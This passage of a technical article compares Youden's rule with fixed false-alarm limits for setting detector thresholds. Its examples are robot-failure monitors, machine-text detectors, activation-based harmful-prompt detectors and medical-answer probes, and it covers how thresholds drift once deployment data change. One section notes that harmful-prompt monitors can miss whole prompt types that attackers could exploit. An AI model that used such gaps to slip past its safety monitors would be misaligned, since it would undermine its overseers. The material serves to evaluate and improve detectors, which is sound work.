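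These ratios weaken the case against Youden's rule. In the use Zhang and colleagues intend, an alarm calls an expert, who takes over from the robot and completes the task. The robot's next round of training includes a recording of the takeover. A needless call takes some of the expert's time, while a miss leaves a failed task and no recording to learn from. Many teams would consider one miss worse than 2.6 needless calls.

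The same reasoning can show that both rules set the threshold too high. At this base rate, Youden's rule implies that a miss is 2.4 times as bad as a needless stop. A team that thinks a miss is ten times as bad should use a lower threshold than either of those tested.

A lower threshold also saves more time on failed rollouts, measured as the share of the maximum rollout length that remains when the alarm comes. Across all values of m, the time saved was between 44.5% and 46.7% with the 10% limit and between 49.8% and 57.4% with Youden's rule. At m = 12, Youden's rule raised it from 45.3% to 54.8%. If missed failures count as saving nothing, a little over half of that increase comes from catching more failures and the rest from earlier alarms.

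However, time saved does not account for the successful rollouts that the detector interrupts, so a detector that raised an alarm in every rollout as soon as the m-in-a-row rule allowed would score best.

### The flat peak in practice

Zhang and colleagues also chose Youden thresholds using the calibration and test rollouts combined. Comparing these with the frozen thresholds shows the effect of using only the small calibration split. At m = 12, the threshold chosen on all the data had a TPR of 82.3% and an FPR of 11.9%. The frozen threshold had an FPR of 18.3%, but its J was only 1.2 points lower. At m = 7, the FPR was 11.7% with the threshold chosen on all the data and 20.2% with the frozen one, and J differed by 1.4 points.

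This pattern is close to what we would expect from the flat peak of J, discussed in the previous section. For a detector with a similar AUROC and 400 cases of each kind, the large-sample calculation gave a typical error of 3.4 points in the FPR and an average loss of 0.5 points in J. The EqC calibration split had roughly 355 failures and 850 successes. Over the eleven values of m, the typical gap between the frozen FPR and the FPR from all the data was 3.7 points, and the average loss in J was 0.5 points.

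The flat peak also explains why accuracy under Youden's rule fell from 86.4% to 83.4% between m = 11 and m = 12, even though AUROC rose from 0.924 to 0.927. Waiting for a twelfth crossing improved the score slightly, but the calibration split happened to give a much lower threshold relative to the score. With thresholds chosen on all the data, accuracy rises slightly, from 86.1% to 86.4%.

Even with 12,000 rollouts, the location of the peak in J remains uncertain. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested Diff-DAgger, an older detector that adds random noise to a planned movement and measures how well the policy can undo it. It averages the result over ten random draws by default. At m = 3, with thresholds chosen on all the data, the FPR under Youden's rule was 19.4% for ten draws, 14.6% for 16 and 21.1% for 32. The three versions were nearly equivalent in AUROC (0.827 to 0.830) and J (53.4%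 to 53.5%), but the 32-draw version would stop over 40% more successful rollouts than the 16-draw version.

The fixed-FPR rule also matched theory. With about 850 successes for calibration, the true FPR of a threshold set for a 10% FPR should vary by about one percentage point between splits. All eleven test FPRs were 0.7 to 2.1 points below 10%, which is unsurprising for thresholds that share one split.

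The result of this comparison depends on the FPR limit, so it doesn't show that a fixed FPR is better than Youden's rule in general. A limit of 16% would have stopped about as many successful rollouts as Youden's rule did on average. The trade-off between misses and false alarms would then have been much the same, and the advantage of the fixed FPR would have been a more predictable number of stops.

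### What the stratified split leaves out

The calibration and test sets had the same mix of conditions, so a change in the data cannot explain why the FPR varied so much under Youden's rule. For the same reason, the steady FPR of 8% to 9% under the fixed limit is close to a best case.

The pooled results, with a base rate of 29%, may also hide large differences between conditions. Only 5.7% of rollouts failed on the original tasks, but 61% failed when the robot started in an altered position. If each rule had the same TPR and FPR in every condition, a miss on the original tasks would have to be at least 13 times as bad as a needless stop for Youden's threshold to be the better choice at m = 11, and 18 times at m = 12. With altered starting positions, the ratios would be 0.5 and 0.7, so Youden's threshold would be better even by accuracy, which weights the two errors equally.

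The TPR and FPR probably vary between conditions. With m = 11 and the threshold chosen for best results, the time saved was 24.7% on the original tasks and 60.8% when the instructions had changed. A team that expects to see mostly one condition should compare the rules on rollouts from that condition.

### Other scores on the same tasks

Zhang and colleagues applied both rules to four more scores. One is a hybrid that applies Diff-DAgger's method to the EqC policy. Two simpler scores use only the last of the policy's ten steps; one is the energy at that step, and the other is how steep the energy is there. The table covers every m from 3 to 13.

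| Score | AUROC | FPR with 10% limit | FPR with Youden | Youden less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EqC | 0.888–0.930 | 7.9–9.3% | 11.8–20.2% | 11 of 11 |
| Hybrid | 0.877–0.898 | 8.8–10.4% | 9.6–19.5% | 11 of 11 |
| Final steepness | 0.871–0.877 | 8.5–9.5% | 7.8–21.6% | 8 of 11 |
| Diff-DAgger | 0.830–0.858 | 8.1–11.0% | 11.0–24.4% | 11 of 11 |
| Final energy | 0.524–0.649 | 9.4–10.8% | 9.0–32.8% | 10 of 11 |

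The fixed limit kept the FPR within a range of three percentage points for every score. Under Youden's rule, the FPR was least stable on the weakest score, final energy, as expected from theory. It was 32.8% at m = 5 and 9.0% at m = 6, although the AUROCs were similar (0.560 and 0.575).

Youden's rule doesn't always give the lower threshold. On final steepness, its FPR was slightly below that of the fixed limit at m = 3, 5 and 8, and its accuracy was equal or higher. Sampling error can make Youden's threshold too high or too low, so the large FPRs seen with EqC are not a constant bias that a designer could correct by raising every threshold a little.

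The choice of rule can change which detector appears better. EqC is more accurate than final steepness at every m with the 10% limit, but less accurate at m = 3, 4, 5 and 7 with Youden's rule. At m = 4 with Youden's rule, final steepness has an accuracy of 83.8% and EqC 80.7%, even though final steepness has the lower AUROC (0.871 versus 0.895). Most of that difference in accuracy comes from EqC's unusually low threshold, which gave it an FPR of 20.0%, compared with 9.5% for final steepness. Comparing detectors at the same FPR avoids this problem.

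The Diff-DAgger row is less comparable with the others because this detector monitors the original π₀ policy and so scores different rollouts. Its accuracy figures imply that 26% to 27% of those rollouts failed, whereas the success rates that Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere for π₀ on the same benchmarks imply a failure rate of about 40%. This mismatch doesn't affect the comparison of the two rules within the row, but it makes the comparison between detectors less certain.

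### A text detector where Youden's rule is stricter

On a very accurate detector, Youden's rule can produce fewer false alarms than a customary FPR limit. *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) compared the rule with a 1% FPR limit on a detector of machine-written text, where machine-written texts again correspond to failures. The detector processes each text with a language model whose weights are fixed, and adds one learned vector to the model's internal activations to push human and machine-written texts further apart. The score measures which group the resulting activations resemble more.

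They calibrated both thresholds on a mix of human-written texts and texts from four language models, then tested them on each model's texts separately. All figures are percentages.

| Texts from | Youden: FPR | TPR | J | 1% limit: FPR | TPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.2 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 0.9 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Google PaLM | 0.2 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 0.8 | 92.1 | 91.3 |
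| Claude Instant | 0.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 1.3 | 99.9 | 98.6 |

The reversal follows from the shape of the two score distributions. In the worked example, the means are 2 standard deviations apart and Youden's threshold has an FPR of 15.9%. If the means were 5.8 standard deviations apart, its FPR would be 0.2%. Under Youden's rule, the FPR depends on how well the detector separates the groups, so retraining a detector and rerunning the rule can greatly change the number of false alarms. With a fixed FPR limit, the target stays the same and a better detector has a higher TPR.

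Liang and Li conclude that Youden's threshold was stricter than necessary, which lowered the detection rate most on PaLM. That is true if a 1% FPR is acceptable. But they also argue that in cases such as academic misconduct, avoiding false accusations matters more than balancing the two errors, and Youden's threshold produced fewer false accusations on all four test sets.

With 1,000 human and 1,000 machine-written texts in each test set, the 1% limit caught 64 more PaLM texts than Youden's rule and wrongly flagged 6 more human ones. With this even split, Youden's threshold is better only if a false accusation is more than about 11 times as bad as a miss. If 10% of students' essays were machine-written, that ratio would fall to about 1.2. On the Claude texts, the 1% limit caught 1 more machine-written text and wrongly flagged 11 more human ones, so Youden's threshold is better there unless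 a miss is far worse than a false accusation.

PaLM also shows a weakness of choosing a threshold on pooled data. Pooled J is high for any threshold that separates the three easy sources, so those sources probably influenced the choice most. Youden's rule then lost 5.8 points of J on PaLM, the fourth source. The 1% limit happened to suit PaLM better, but it also uses a single threshold for texts of very different difficulty.

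Under the fixed limit, the FPRs range from 0.8% to 1.3%, close to the target. Liang and Li call them consistent with their mathematical guarantee, but this is a weak test. With 1,000 calibration texts, the guarantee allows the true FPR to differ from the target by up to 4.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, so an FPR of 5% would also have been consistent with it. The exact calculation in the previous section gives much tighter limits.

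### When the calibration data contain no failures

*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) describes a robot monitor that measures how far the policy's internal state is from the states seen in successful runs. It suggests setting the threshold at a high percentile of the successes' scores if only successes are available, and searching for the threshold with the best value of a criterion such as Youden's J if there are labelled failures as well. The percentile rule targets a chosen false-alarm rate, while Youden's J balances false alarms against missed failures, so a team that switches to Youden's rule after collecting some failures may see its false-alarm rate change even though the monitor is the same.

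Lyu and colleagues tested the monitor as a gate on a physical robot arm, in trials near the edge of its workspace. Without the gate, the arm's built-in protection stopped it in all 20 trials. With the gate, the monitor halted the arm early in 16 of 20 trials, and the protective stop occurred in the other four. This is a TPR of 80% (95% confidence interval 56% to 94%). Because every ungated run failed, these trials don't measure how often the gate halts the arm needlessly, and a gate that always halted the arm immediately would have had a higher TPR. Choosing between threshold rules would also require a similar number of trials in which the robot succeeds without help.

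In simulations with OpenVLA-OFT, another robot policy, 574 of 600 rollouts succeeded, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 95.7% accurate. The eight scores compared had accuracies between 91.0% and 93.4%. The monitor was the most accurate and had an AUROC of 0.863, so it ranked failures well, but at the threshold used it made more errors than a detector that never raised an alarm. It could still be worth using if a miss does much more harm than a needless halt.

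### Thresholds that change over time and combined alarms

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) use only successful rollouts to set thresholds that change as the task progresses. Their detector, FIPER, has one score for how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and another for how uncertain the policy is about its next movements. It adds up each score over a short window of recent steps.

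In successful rollouts, both scores tend to vary with the stage of the task and are often lowest at the start. Suppose a score stays below 1.5 while the robot reaches for an object and below 3.5 while it grasps it. A constant threshold must be at least 3.5 to avoid ever stopping a successful rollout. If something goes wrong during the reach and the score rises to 3, the detector misses it. A threshold of 1.5 for the reach and 3.5 for the grasp would catch the problem with no extra false alarms.

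FIPER calculates its changing threshold by splitting the successful rollouts into two groups. It uses one group to calculate the average score at each moment, and the other to determine how far above that average the threshold must be for a chosen share of rollouts to stay below it throughout. The guarantee therefore applies to whole rollouts.

This method is hard to use when few rollouts succeed, because it splits them into two groups. With ten successful rollouts split evenly, only five are left to set the distance above the average. Even if the threshold is high enough that none of those five raises a false alarm, the average false-alarm rate for new rollouts is 1/6, or 17%, compared with 9.1% for a constant threshold at the highest score of all ten.

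FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are above their thresholds. Römer, Kobras and their co-authors chose this rule because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, and because brief uncertainty also occurs in successful rollouts. Requiring both scores cannot produce more false alarms than using either one alone, so a limit on false alarms that holds for each score also holds for the combination, but it cannot catch more failures either. Raising an alarm when either score crosses its threshold catches at least as many failures as using one score alone, but produces at least as many false alarms.

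The thresholds matter more than whether the rule requires both detectors to flag a case or only one. The table shows results for two copies of the detector from the worked example, with scores assumed to be independent among failures and among non-failures.

| Alarm when | Thresholds | FPR | TPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score crosses, used alone | 10% FPR | 10% | 76% | 0.66 |
| Both cross | 10% FPR each | 1% | 58% | 0.57 |
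| Either crosses | 10% FPR each | 19% | 94% | 0.75 |
| Both cross | 10% FPR combined | 10% | 88% | 0.78 |
| Either crosses | 10% FPR combined | 10% | 87% | 0.77 |

When the two thresholds are set separately, an alarm that requires either one to be crossed appears much better by Youden's J, while an alarm that requires both appears much better by false alarms. Once the thresholds are reset so that the combined alarm has an FPR of 10%, the two rules catch almost the same share of failures, and each outperforms a single score. A designer who sets the thresholds separately and then requires both to be crossed gets a much stricter alarm than intended. It stays within the false-alarm limit but misses failures that a looser alarm could have caught within the same limit.

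In practice, the two scores are rarely independent, since an unfamiliar scene often makes the policy uncertain too. The more closely they agree, the less the second one adds. A designer should therefore set the thresholds by measuring the combined alarm's error rates on whole rollouts, instead of multiplying the error rates of the separate scores.

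## Tests in which the data change after calibration

Zhang and colleagues tested their frozen thresholds on rollouts with the same mix of conditions as the calibration split, but that mix seldom stays the same in deployment. Users phrase requests in new ways, operators move robots to new rooms, and developers update the system that the detector monitors. The effect on a frozen threshold depends on whether failures have become more or less common, scores have drifted up or down, or failures and non-failures have become harder to tell apart.

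### How each change affects the worked detector

In the worked example, the detector's scores have a mean of 0 for non-failures and 2 for failures, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In the table, the data change but two of the detector's thresholds stay fixed, Youden's at 1.00 and the 5% FPR limit at 1.64.

| Change | AUROC | Youden: TPR / FPR | 5% limit: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
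| None | 0.921 | 84.1% / 15.9% | 63.9% / 5.0% |
| Base rate rises from 1% to 10% | 0.921 | 84.1% / 15.9% | 63.9% / 5.0% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.921 | 93.3% / 30.9% | 80.4% / 12.6% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.921 | 69.1% / 6.7% | 44.2% / 1.6% |
| Only non-failures rise by 0.5 | 0.856 | 84.1% / 30.9% | 63.9% / 12.6% |
| Only failures fall by 1 | 0.760 | 50.0% / 15.9% | 26.0% / 5.0% |

A change in the base rate does not affect the TPR, the FPR or Youden's threshold, but it changes precision, accuracy and cost. For example, a threshold of 2.15 had the lowest cost at a base rate of 1% when a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm. If the base rate rises to 10%, precision at that threshold rises from 22% to 76% and accuracy falls from 97.9% to 93.0%. The lowest-cost threshold is then 0.95, with a cost of about 3,000 per 10,000 cases, compared with about 5,700 at 2.15.

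When all the scores rise together, the ranking of cases stays the same, but a fixed threshold produces more false alarms. Among 10,000 cases with 100 failures, false alarms at Youden's threshold rise from 1,571 to about 3,055. At a threshold set for a 1% FPR, the FPR rises to 3.4% and false alarms rise from 99 to 336, a larger relative increase but a smaller absolute one. J at Youden's threshold falls only from 0.683 to 0.625 because the TPR rises too, so a team that tracked J or balanced accuracy might hardly notice that false alarms had nearly doubled.

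In the last row, failures have started to resemble successes. The FPR is unchanged, so operators see the usual number of false alarms while the share of missed failures rises from 16% to 50%. Moving the threshold to its new best position, 0.5, would raise J only from 0.34 to 0.38, so the detector needs a better score.

### Failures that become more or less common

Base rates can differ widely between uses of the same models. *HalluScan* covers three subject areas with 200 answers each, and the hallucination rate in one area was 37 times that in another. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the lower rate was at most 2.7%, or five wrong answers out of 200. That is far too few to choose a Youden threshold for that area, although the 195 or more correct answers would be enough to set a fixed-FPR threshold.

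F1 is a poor way to compare areas whose base rates differ this much. Suppose the base rates are 2.5% and 92.5%, and the worked detector runs at Youden's threshold in both areas with the same TPR and FPR. Its F1 is 0.21 in the first area and 0.91 in the second, where flagging every answer would score 0.96. A change in F1 between two datasets is therefore no evidence about the threshold unless the base rates match.

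Pooling such areas also distorts AUROC, which, within a single area, doesn't depend on the base rate. With 200 answers from each of these two hypothetical areas, a score that only identified the area would have a pooled AUROC of 0.95 without separating right from wrong answers in either. Self-Evaluation, the best of the six methods in *HalluScan*, had a pooled AUROC of 0.688. Some of that may come from telling the areas apart, but checking this would require per-area AUROCs.

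A higher base rate can also hide a rise in the false-positive rate (FPR). In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran a cough classifier with a fixed threshold of 0.7 on two public sound collections. Coughs, the positive class, make up 2% of ESC-50, a curated set of short clips, and 22% of Coswara, which volunteers recorded on their own devices. Precision and recall were both higher on Coswara (50.6% and 82.8%) than on ESC-50 (40.0% and 80.0%), but the FPR calculated from these figures was also much higher, at 23% compared with 2.4%. If the FPR had stayed at 2.4%, precision on Coswara would have been about 91%.

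Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, measured how much of a threshold's error comes from the base rate. The predictor follows a software agent working on one of 500 programming tasks and estimates the run's probabilities of success and failure. It stops the run as soon as either probability reaches 0.95. Cao trained it on nine agents and applied it to a tenth, repeating this for each of the ten.

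Over 4,989 runs, the predictor made 2,465 success calls, of which 94.6% were right, and 357 failure calls, of which 85.4% were right. Its average stated probability was about 96% for both kinds of call. For individual agents, the precision of success calls ranged from 78.3% for GPT-5 mini to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. All of Gemini 3 Pro's runs in the test succeeded, so every success call on them was right and all 25 failure calls were wrong.

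Cao then adjusted the probabilities to each agent's actual success rate, using the kind of odds correction Elkan gives. Across all failure calls, the gap between stated probability and observed frequency shrank from 10.6 to 4.2 percentage points. For success calls on GPT-5 mini, it shrank only from 18.6 to 14.2 points. The correction accounts only for the base rate, so the remaining gap suggests that the predictor gave GPT-5 mini's unsuccessful runs higher probabilities of success than it gave unsuccessful runs by the agents in its training data.

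A stricter threshold didn't help with GPT-5 mini. In a follow-up in which the predictor trained on eight agents at a time, raising the threshold from 0.900 to 0.975 widened that agent's typical gap from 11.3 to 17.0 points, even after the base-rate correction. The predictor's stated confidence rose faster than its accuracy.

The problem was smaller for most agents. When one predictor scored two unseen agents, the two agents' gaps typically differed by 1.8 points for success calls and 3.9 for failure calls. An average over agents would therefore make the 0.95 threshold look safe even though it was unreliable for a few of them. The correction also requires the new agent's true success rate, which a team doesn't have until some of that agent's runs have finished.

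### Ordinary users' prompts

A false alarm from a harmful-prompt detector means blocking or reviewing a legitimate request. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for signs of harmful intent in a language model's internal activity as it reads a prompt. They set thresholds to allow 5% false alarms on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users.

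The table gives the FPR of a detector called MTK on ToxicChat with each of four language models. The last column shows how many standard deviations the non-failure scores would have to rise to produce that FPR, if they were normally distributed and their spread stayed the same.

| Language model | Intended FPR | FPR on users' prompts | Equivalent rise in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 5% | 23.6% | 0.93 |
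| Llama-3 | 5% | 11.6% | 0.45 |
| Mistral | 5% | 27.2% | 1.04 |
| Vicuna | 5% | 25.2% | 0.98 |

Setting a threshold on 200 prompts introduces a chance error of only about 1.6 percentage points, so an unlucky calibration split cannot explain these rates. The problem also isn't specific to ToxicChat, since the Llama-2 threshold had an FPR of 20.0% on WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts. A simpler detector, a linear classifier on Llama-2's internal activity, had an FPR of 19.8% on ToxicChat.

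Tehabsim and colleagues did not test Youden's rule, but a drift of this size would be worse for a threshold in a denser part of the score distribution. If the non-failure scores in the worked example rose by 0.93, Youden's threshold would flag 47% of non-failures.

The loose thresholds also made detection look better than it was. With the Dolly threshold on Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of harmful prompts across twelve types, but it also flagged nearly a quarter of ordinary users' prompts. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts reduced false alarms, but the detectors then caught few harmful prompts of some types, including types on which their AUROC was high.

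AUROC hid this because it averages over every FPR, and an average TPR over twelve types can hide it too. A detector that catches every example of eleven types and none of the twelfth still has an average TPR of 92%, but anyone who finds the twelfth type can get past it every time.

### A reference set that changed the scores

Some detectors score each new case by comparing it with a stored set of reference examples. MTK, for example, uses 1,600 prompts, half of them harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the harmful references and found that detection of particular types of harmful prompt could change substantially. Better coverage of one type sometimes reduced coverage of others. They reset the threshold after each replacement, which is necessary whenever a reference set is updated because the update also changes the scores of harmless prompts.

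In the cough study, a threshold failed because of the reference set, even though the recordings were of the same kind. After the classifier reports a cough, a second check measures how far the recording's internal representation lies from the average of known coughs and rejects the report if the distance is too large. Solkhan and colleagues set the cut-off at 39.5, which maximised F1 on the validation half of Coswara, and applied it unchanged to the other half.

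| | Validation half | Test half |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 82.0% | 34.3% |
| Precision | 96.8% | 88.6% |
| Recall | 71.1% | 21.3% |
| Average distance of correctly detected coughs | 30.8 | 44.7 |

The validation coughs were closer because they were themselves the reference set. The check uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in each direction relative to the spread of the reference coughs in that direction. For n normally distributed reference coughs in d dimensions, the average squared distance is close to d for the reference coughs themselves and about

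d·n/(n − d)

for new ones. The two agree when n is much larger than d. The average of 30.8 on the reference coughs implies at least 950 dimensions, and there were probably about 1,900 reference coughs, since the test half had 1,899 correct detections. With d = 960 and n = 1,900, the formulas give typical distances of 31 and 44, very close to the measured 30.8 and 44.7. Reusing the same coughs can therefore account for almost the entire shift.

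Solkhan and colleagues also attribute the failure to the reference set, but they conclude that such thresholds do not transfer even between two halves of one dataset, and they use AUROC as their main measure. The simpler lesson is to use one set of coughs as the reference and a separate set to choose the threshold, especially when a detector estimates many quantities from few examples, as this one does. The distance still separated false coughs from true ones well on the test half, with an AUROC of 0.86. A threshold that kept 90% of the true coughs removed 65% of the false ones and raised precision from 59.9% to 79.5%. Those figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose the threshold using the test data.

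### Medical answers in four writing styles

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) report the most striking spread of Youden thresholds in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict from a language model's internal activity whether a medical answer is correct. Another language model rewrote 500 exam questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, in four styles. The researchers trained the probes on 400 questions in textbook style and tested them on the other 100 in every style.

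A probe's score is the probability that the answer is right, so the probe raises an alarm when the score falls below the cut-off. The next table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The TPR and FPR at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 follow from the accuracy and F1 that Mishra and colleagues report, with wrong answers counted as failures.

| Style | AUROC | Youden cut-off | TPR at 0.5 | FPR at 0.5 | J at 0.5 | Best J |
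|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.808 | 0.64 | 74% | 26% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 0.730 | 0.97 | 78% | 49% | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Clinical note | 0.681 | 1.00 | 35% | 16% | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.04 | 81% | 55% | 0.26 | 0.36 |

At the same cut-off, the detector flags 16% of correct answers in clinical notes and 55% in colloquial writing. A hospital that tested it on textbook prose would expect 26%. The change is larger with Gemma-3-4B, where the false positive rate at a cut-off of 0.5 rises from 34% on textbook answers to 89% on clinical notes.

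The range of cut-offs from 0.04 to 1.00 exaggerates the instability. Mishra and colleagues chose each cut-off on a separate test set of 200 answers, so some of the spread is chance error. They also picked the best layer of the language model separately for each style, so the cut-offs may belong to different probes. Finally, many scores were close to 0 or 1, where a tiny shift in ranking can change the best cut-off greatly.

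Mishra and colleagues conclude that the ranking survives a change of style and the scale of the scores does not, but their results show more damage to the ranking than this implies. In colloquial style, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to its best position raises J from 0.26 to at most 0.36, still well below the 0.53 available in textbook style. Across all four language models, the best cut-off for each of the three non-textbook styles was on average 4.8 percentage points more accurate than 0.5. Choosing the best cut-off on the test set also gained 3.0 points on textbook answers, where nothing had changed. The best achievable accuracy was 7.6 points lower in the other styles than in textbook style.

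Moving to another exam hurt the probes' performance more than changing the style did. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the probes' average AUROC was 0.56, down from 0.78. If the ROC curve is concave, an AUROC of 0.56 means J can be at most 0.12 at any threshold. Mishra and colleagues reworded 100 of these questions in the style of the original exam without changing the answers, but this made no difference. When they also had the answers rewritten by the language model that had written the training examples, AUROC rose to 0.73.

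The rewriting model may have given the probes an unintended cue, because it tended to make correct answers slightly longer than wrong ones. Word count alone had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten answers. A probe that relies partly on length would be worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones when they came from another source, whatever its threshold.

### Social-media posts about new disasters

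*CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) compared frozen Youden and fixed-FPR thresholds for the same detectors on new material. The detectors are meant to recognise machine-written posts about disasters, because such posts could send rescuers where nobody needs help. A false alarm may lead to a genuine call for help being discarded. The calibration data contained 6,000 posts about 42 disasters, and the test data contained 12,000 posts about nine others. In each set, half the posts were machine-written, a quarter were written by people, and a quarter were written by people and then proofread by a language model.

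The table shows some of the detectors. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars measure how predictable a post is to a pair of language models from the named family. The judge is a language model that Zhou and Zhan asked for a verdict. OSM-Det is designed for social media.

| Detector | AUROC | Youden: TPR / FPR | 5% limit: TPR / FPR | 1% limit: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT, Qwen | 0.421 | 83.5% / 88.3% | 2.1% / 3.3% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
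| Fast-DetectGPT, Mistral | 0.435 | 0.6% / 0.6% | 1.5% / 1.6% | 0.4% / 0.3% |
| Binoculars, Falcon | 0.492 | 5.1% / 4.1% | 3.2% / 2.5% | 0.6% / 0.3% |
| Binoculars, Gemma | 0.491 | 41.1% / 41.4% | 2.2% / 1.9% | 0.3% / 0.4% |
| Judge, Llama | 0.421 | 99.7% / 99.8% | 0.8% / 1.4% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| OSM-Det | 0.521 | 90.2% / 86.1% | 10.4% / 6.7% | 2.4% / 1.4% |
| OSM-Det, adapted | 0.817 | 57.8% / 14.1% | 28.1% / 1.7% | 15.6% / 0.3% |

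All the detectors except the adapted one rank posts at about the level of chance, or slightly worse, so no threshold can make them useful, but the rules fail in very different ways. Zhou and Zhan report a Youden threshold for 13 of these 15 near-chance detectors, and the FPR at those thresholds on the new disasters ranged from 0.6% to 99.8%. J was between −0.07 and 0.04 throughout. For detectors this weak, J is nearly the same at every threshold, so where it peaks is a matter of chance.

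With the 5% limit, the same 15 detectors had FPRs between 1.4% and 6.7%. They caught almost nothing, but they also flagged few genuine posts. This is an advantage of the fixed-FPR rule when no one can be sure that a detector will work on new material. A useless detector does limited harm under this rule, whereas with a Youden threshold it might discard nearly every genuine post.

The adapted detector allows a more useful comparison because its scores help distinguish machine-written posts from human ones. Zhou and Zhan refitted the last stage of OSM-Det on posts about 23 of the calibration disasters, used ten others to choose between versions, and set the thresholds on the remaining nine. On the test posts, Youden's threshold had a J of 0.44, compared with 0.26 for the 5% limit. It caught 1,782 more of the 6,000 machine-written posts and wrongly flagged 744 more of the 6,000 human ones. With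 equal numbers of each, Youden's threshold is the better choice unless a false alarm is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a miss.

Machine-written posts are unlikely to make up half of real disaster posts. If they made up 1%, Youden's threshold would catch about 30 more of them in every 10,000 posts but discard about 1,230 more human-written ones. A miss would then have to be about 41 times as bad as a false alarm to justify using Youden's threshold.

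The scores had drifted in a direction that lowered both the FPR and the TPR. With a limit of 5%, the frozen threshold had an FPR of 1.7% and a TPR of 28.1%. On the test data's own ROC curve, the adapted detector has a TPR of 40.0% at an FPR of 5%, almost 12 percentage points higher. With a limit of 1%, the frozen threshold had an FPR of 0.3% and a TPR of 15.6%, compared with 23.8% at an actual FPR of 1%.

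Frozen thresholds can therefore stay within their limits on new data. Counting the adapted detector, 13 of the 16 thresholds set for a 5% limit stayed within it, as did 15 of the 16 set for a 1% limit. The largest excess was 1.7 percentage points. All of these detectors scored the same posts, so the results are far from independent. The limits held largely because human posts about the new disasters scored lower than those in the calibration data. In the study of harmful prompts, ordinary users' prompts scored higher, and the limits did not hold.

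An AUROC of 0.817 may also overstate how well the adapted detector would do elsewhere. Zhou and Zhan trained a classifier on seven surface features, such as post length and the presence of a hashtag or link, and it separated original human posts from plain machine-written ones with an AUROC of 0.784. When they removed the hashtags, links and similar markers from all posts and retrained the adapted detector, its AUROC on the same comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594. The calibration and test posts came from the same production process, so both contained these markers. A different generator could leave them out, and the detector would then separate human and machine-written posts poorly, even with a newly calibrated threshold.

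### Finding out what has changed

Each kind of change needs a different repair, but the share of cases flagged is not enough to identify which one has occurred. At Youden's threshold and a base rate of 1%, the detector in the worked example flags 16.6% of cases. If this share rises to 31.5%, the scores may have drifted up by 0.5, or the base rate may have risen to 23%.

A reviewer can distinguish these explanations by checking a few alarms by hand. If the base rate has risen, 61% of the alarms are real, so the reviewer would expect to find about 12 real failures in 20 alarms. If the scores have drifted, only 3% are real, and the reviewer would expect to find fewer than one.

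Failures that have come to resemble successes are much harder to notice. If the mean score of failures falls from 2 to 1, the share of cases flagged falls only from 16.6% to 16.2%. Missed failures make up about 0.6% of the unflagged cases, so a reviewer would have to check nearly 1,700 of those cases to find ten. It takes less work to gather evidence from failures that come to light in other ways, such as through a user's complaint or a failed task, but these may be easier to recognise than the ones nobody reports.

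### Repairs and safety margins

A new base rate requires no change to a Youden or fixed-FPR threshold, but a cost-based threshold needs the new rate. The formula that Collot and colleagues use to compare models can also supply it. If the detector flags a share y of cases, the base rate is

(y − FPR)/(TPR − FPR),

provided that the TPR and FPR have not changed. With calibrated probabilities, the odds correction then adapts the scores and the cost-based cut-off stays the same. Cao's results show the limits of this repair, since it removed most of the overall gap for failure calls and left the largest errors on individual agents nearly intact.

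When scores drift, a fixed-FPR threshold is easier to reset than Youden's because it needs only new non-failures. Tehabsim and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts from real users for this. Youden's rule also needs new failures, which may take months to collect. Where failures are rare, a team can even reset a fixed-FPR threshold with unlabelled cases. If 1% of recent cases are failures and the team flags the highest-scoring 5% of them all, the true FPR of the detector in the worked example is 4.4%, close to the intended 5%. If 10% are failures, they fill so much of the top 5% that the FPR drops to 1.2% and the TPR to 39%.

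Another option is to set a separate threshold for each environment or style of writing, which requires enough calibration data from each one and a reliable way to tell which is in use. A related repair rescales the probabilities separately for each style. When Mishra and colleagues did this with a fitted logistic curve, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency fell from 0.34 to 0.14, which is still too wide to rely on a cut-off calculated from costs. Rescaling of this kind doesn't change the ranking, so it could not restore the AUROC that the probes had lost.

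When the groups' scores overlap, the developer has to change the detector. Refitting the last stage of OSM-Det on disaster posts raised its AUROC from 0.521 to 0.817, while new thresholds alone had not helped. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on a mixture of all four styles, which raised AUROC on the three unfamiliar styles by an average of 0.06 and lowered it on textbook answers by at most 0.03. Either change produces new scores, so the developer also has to choose a new threshold.

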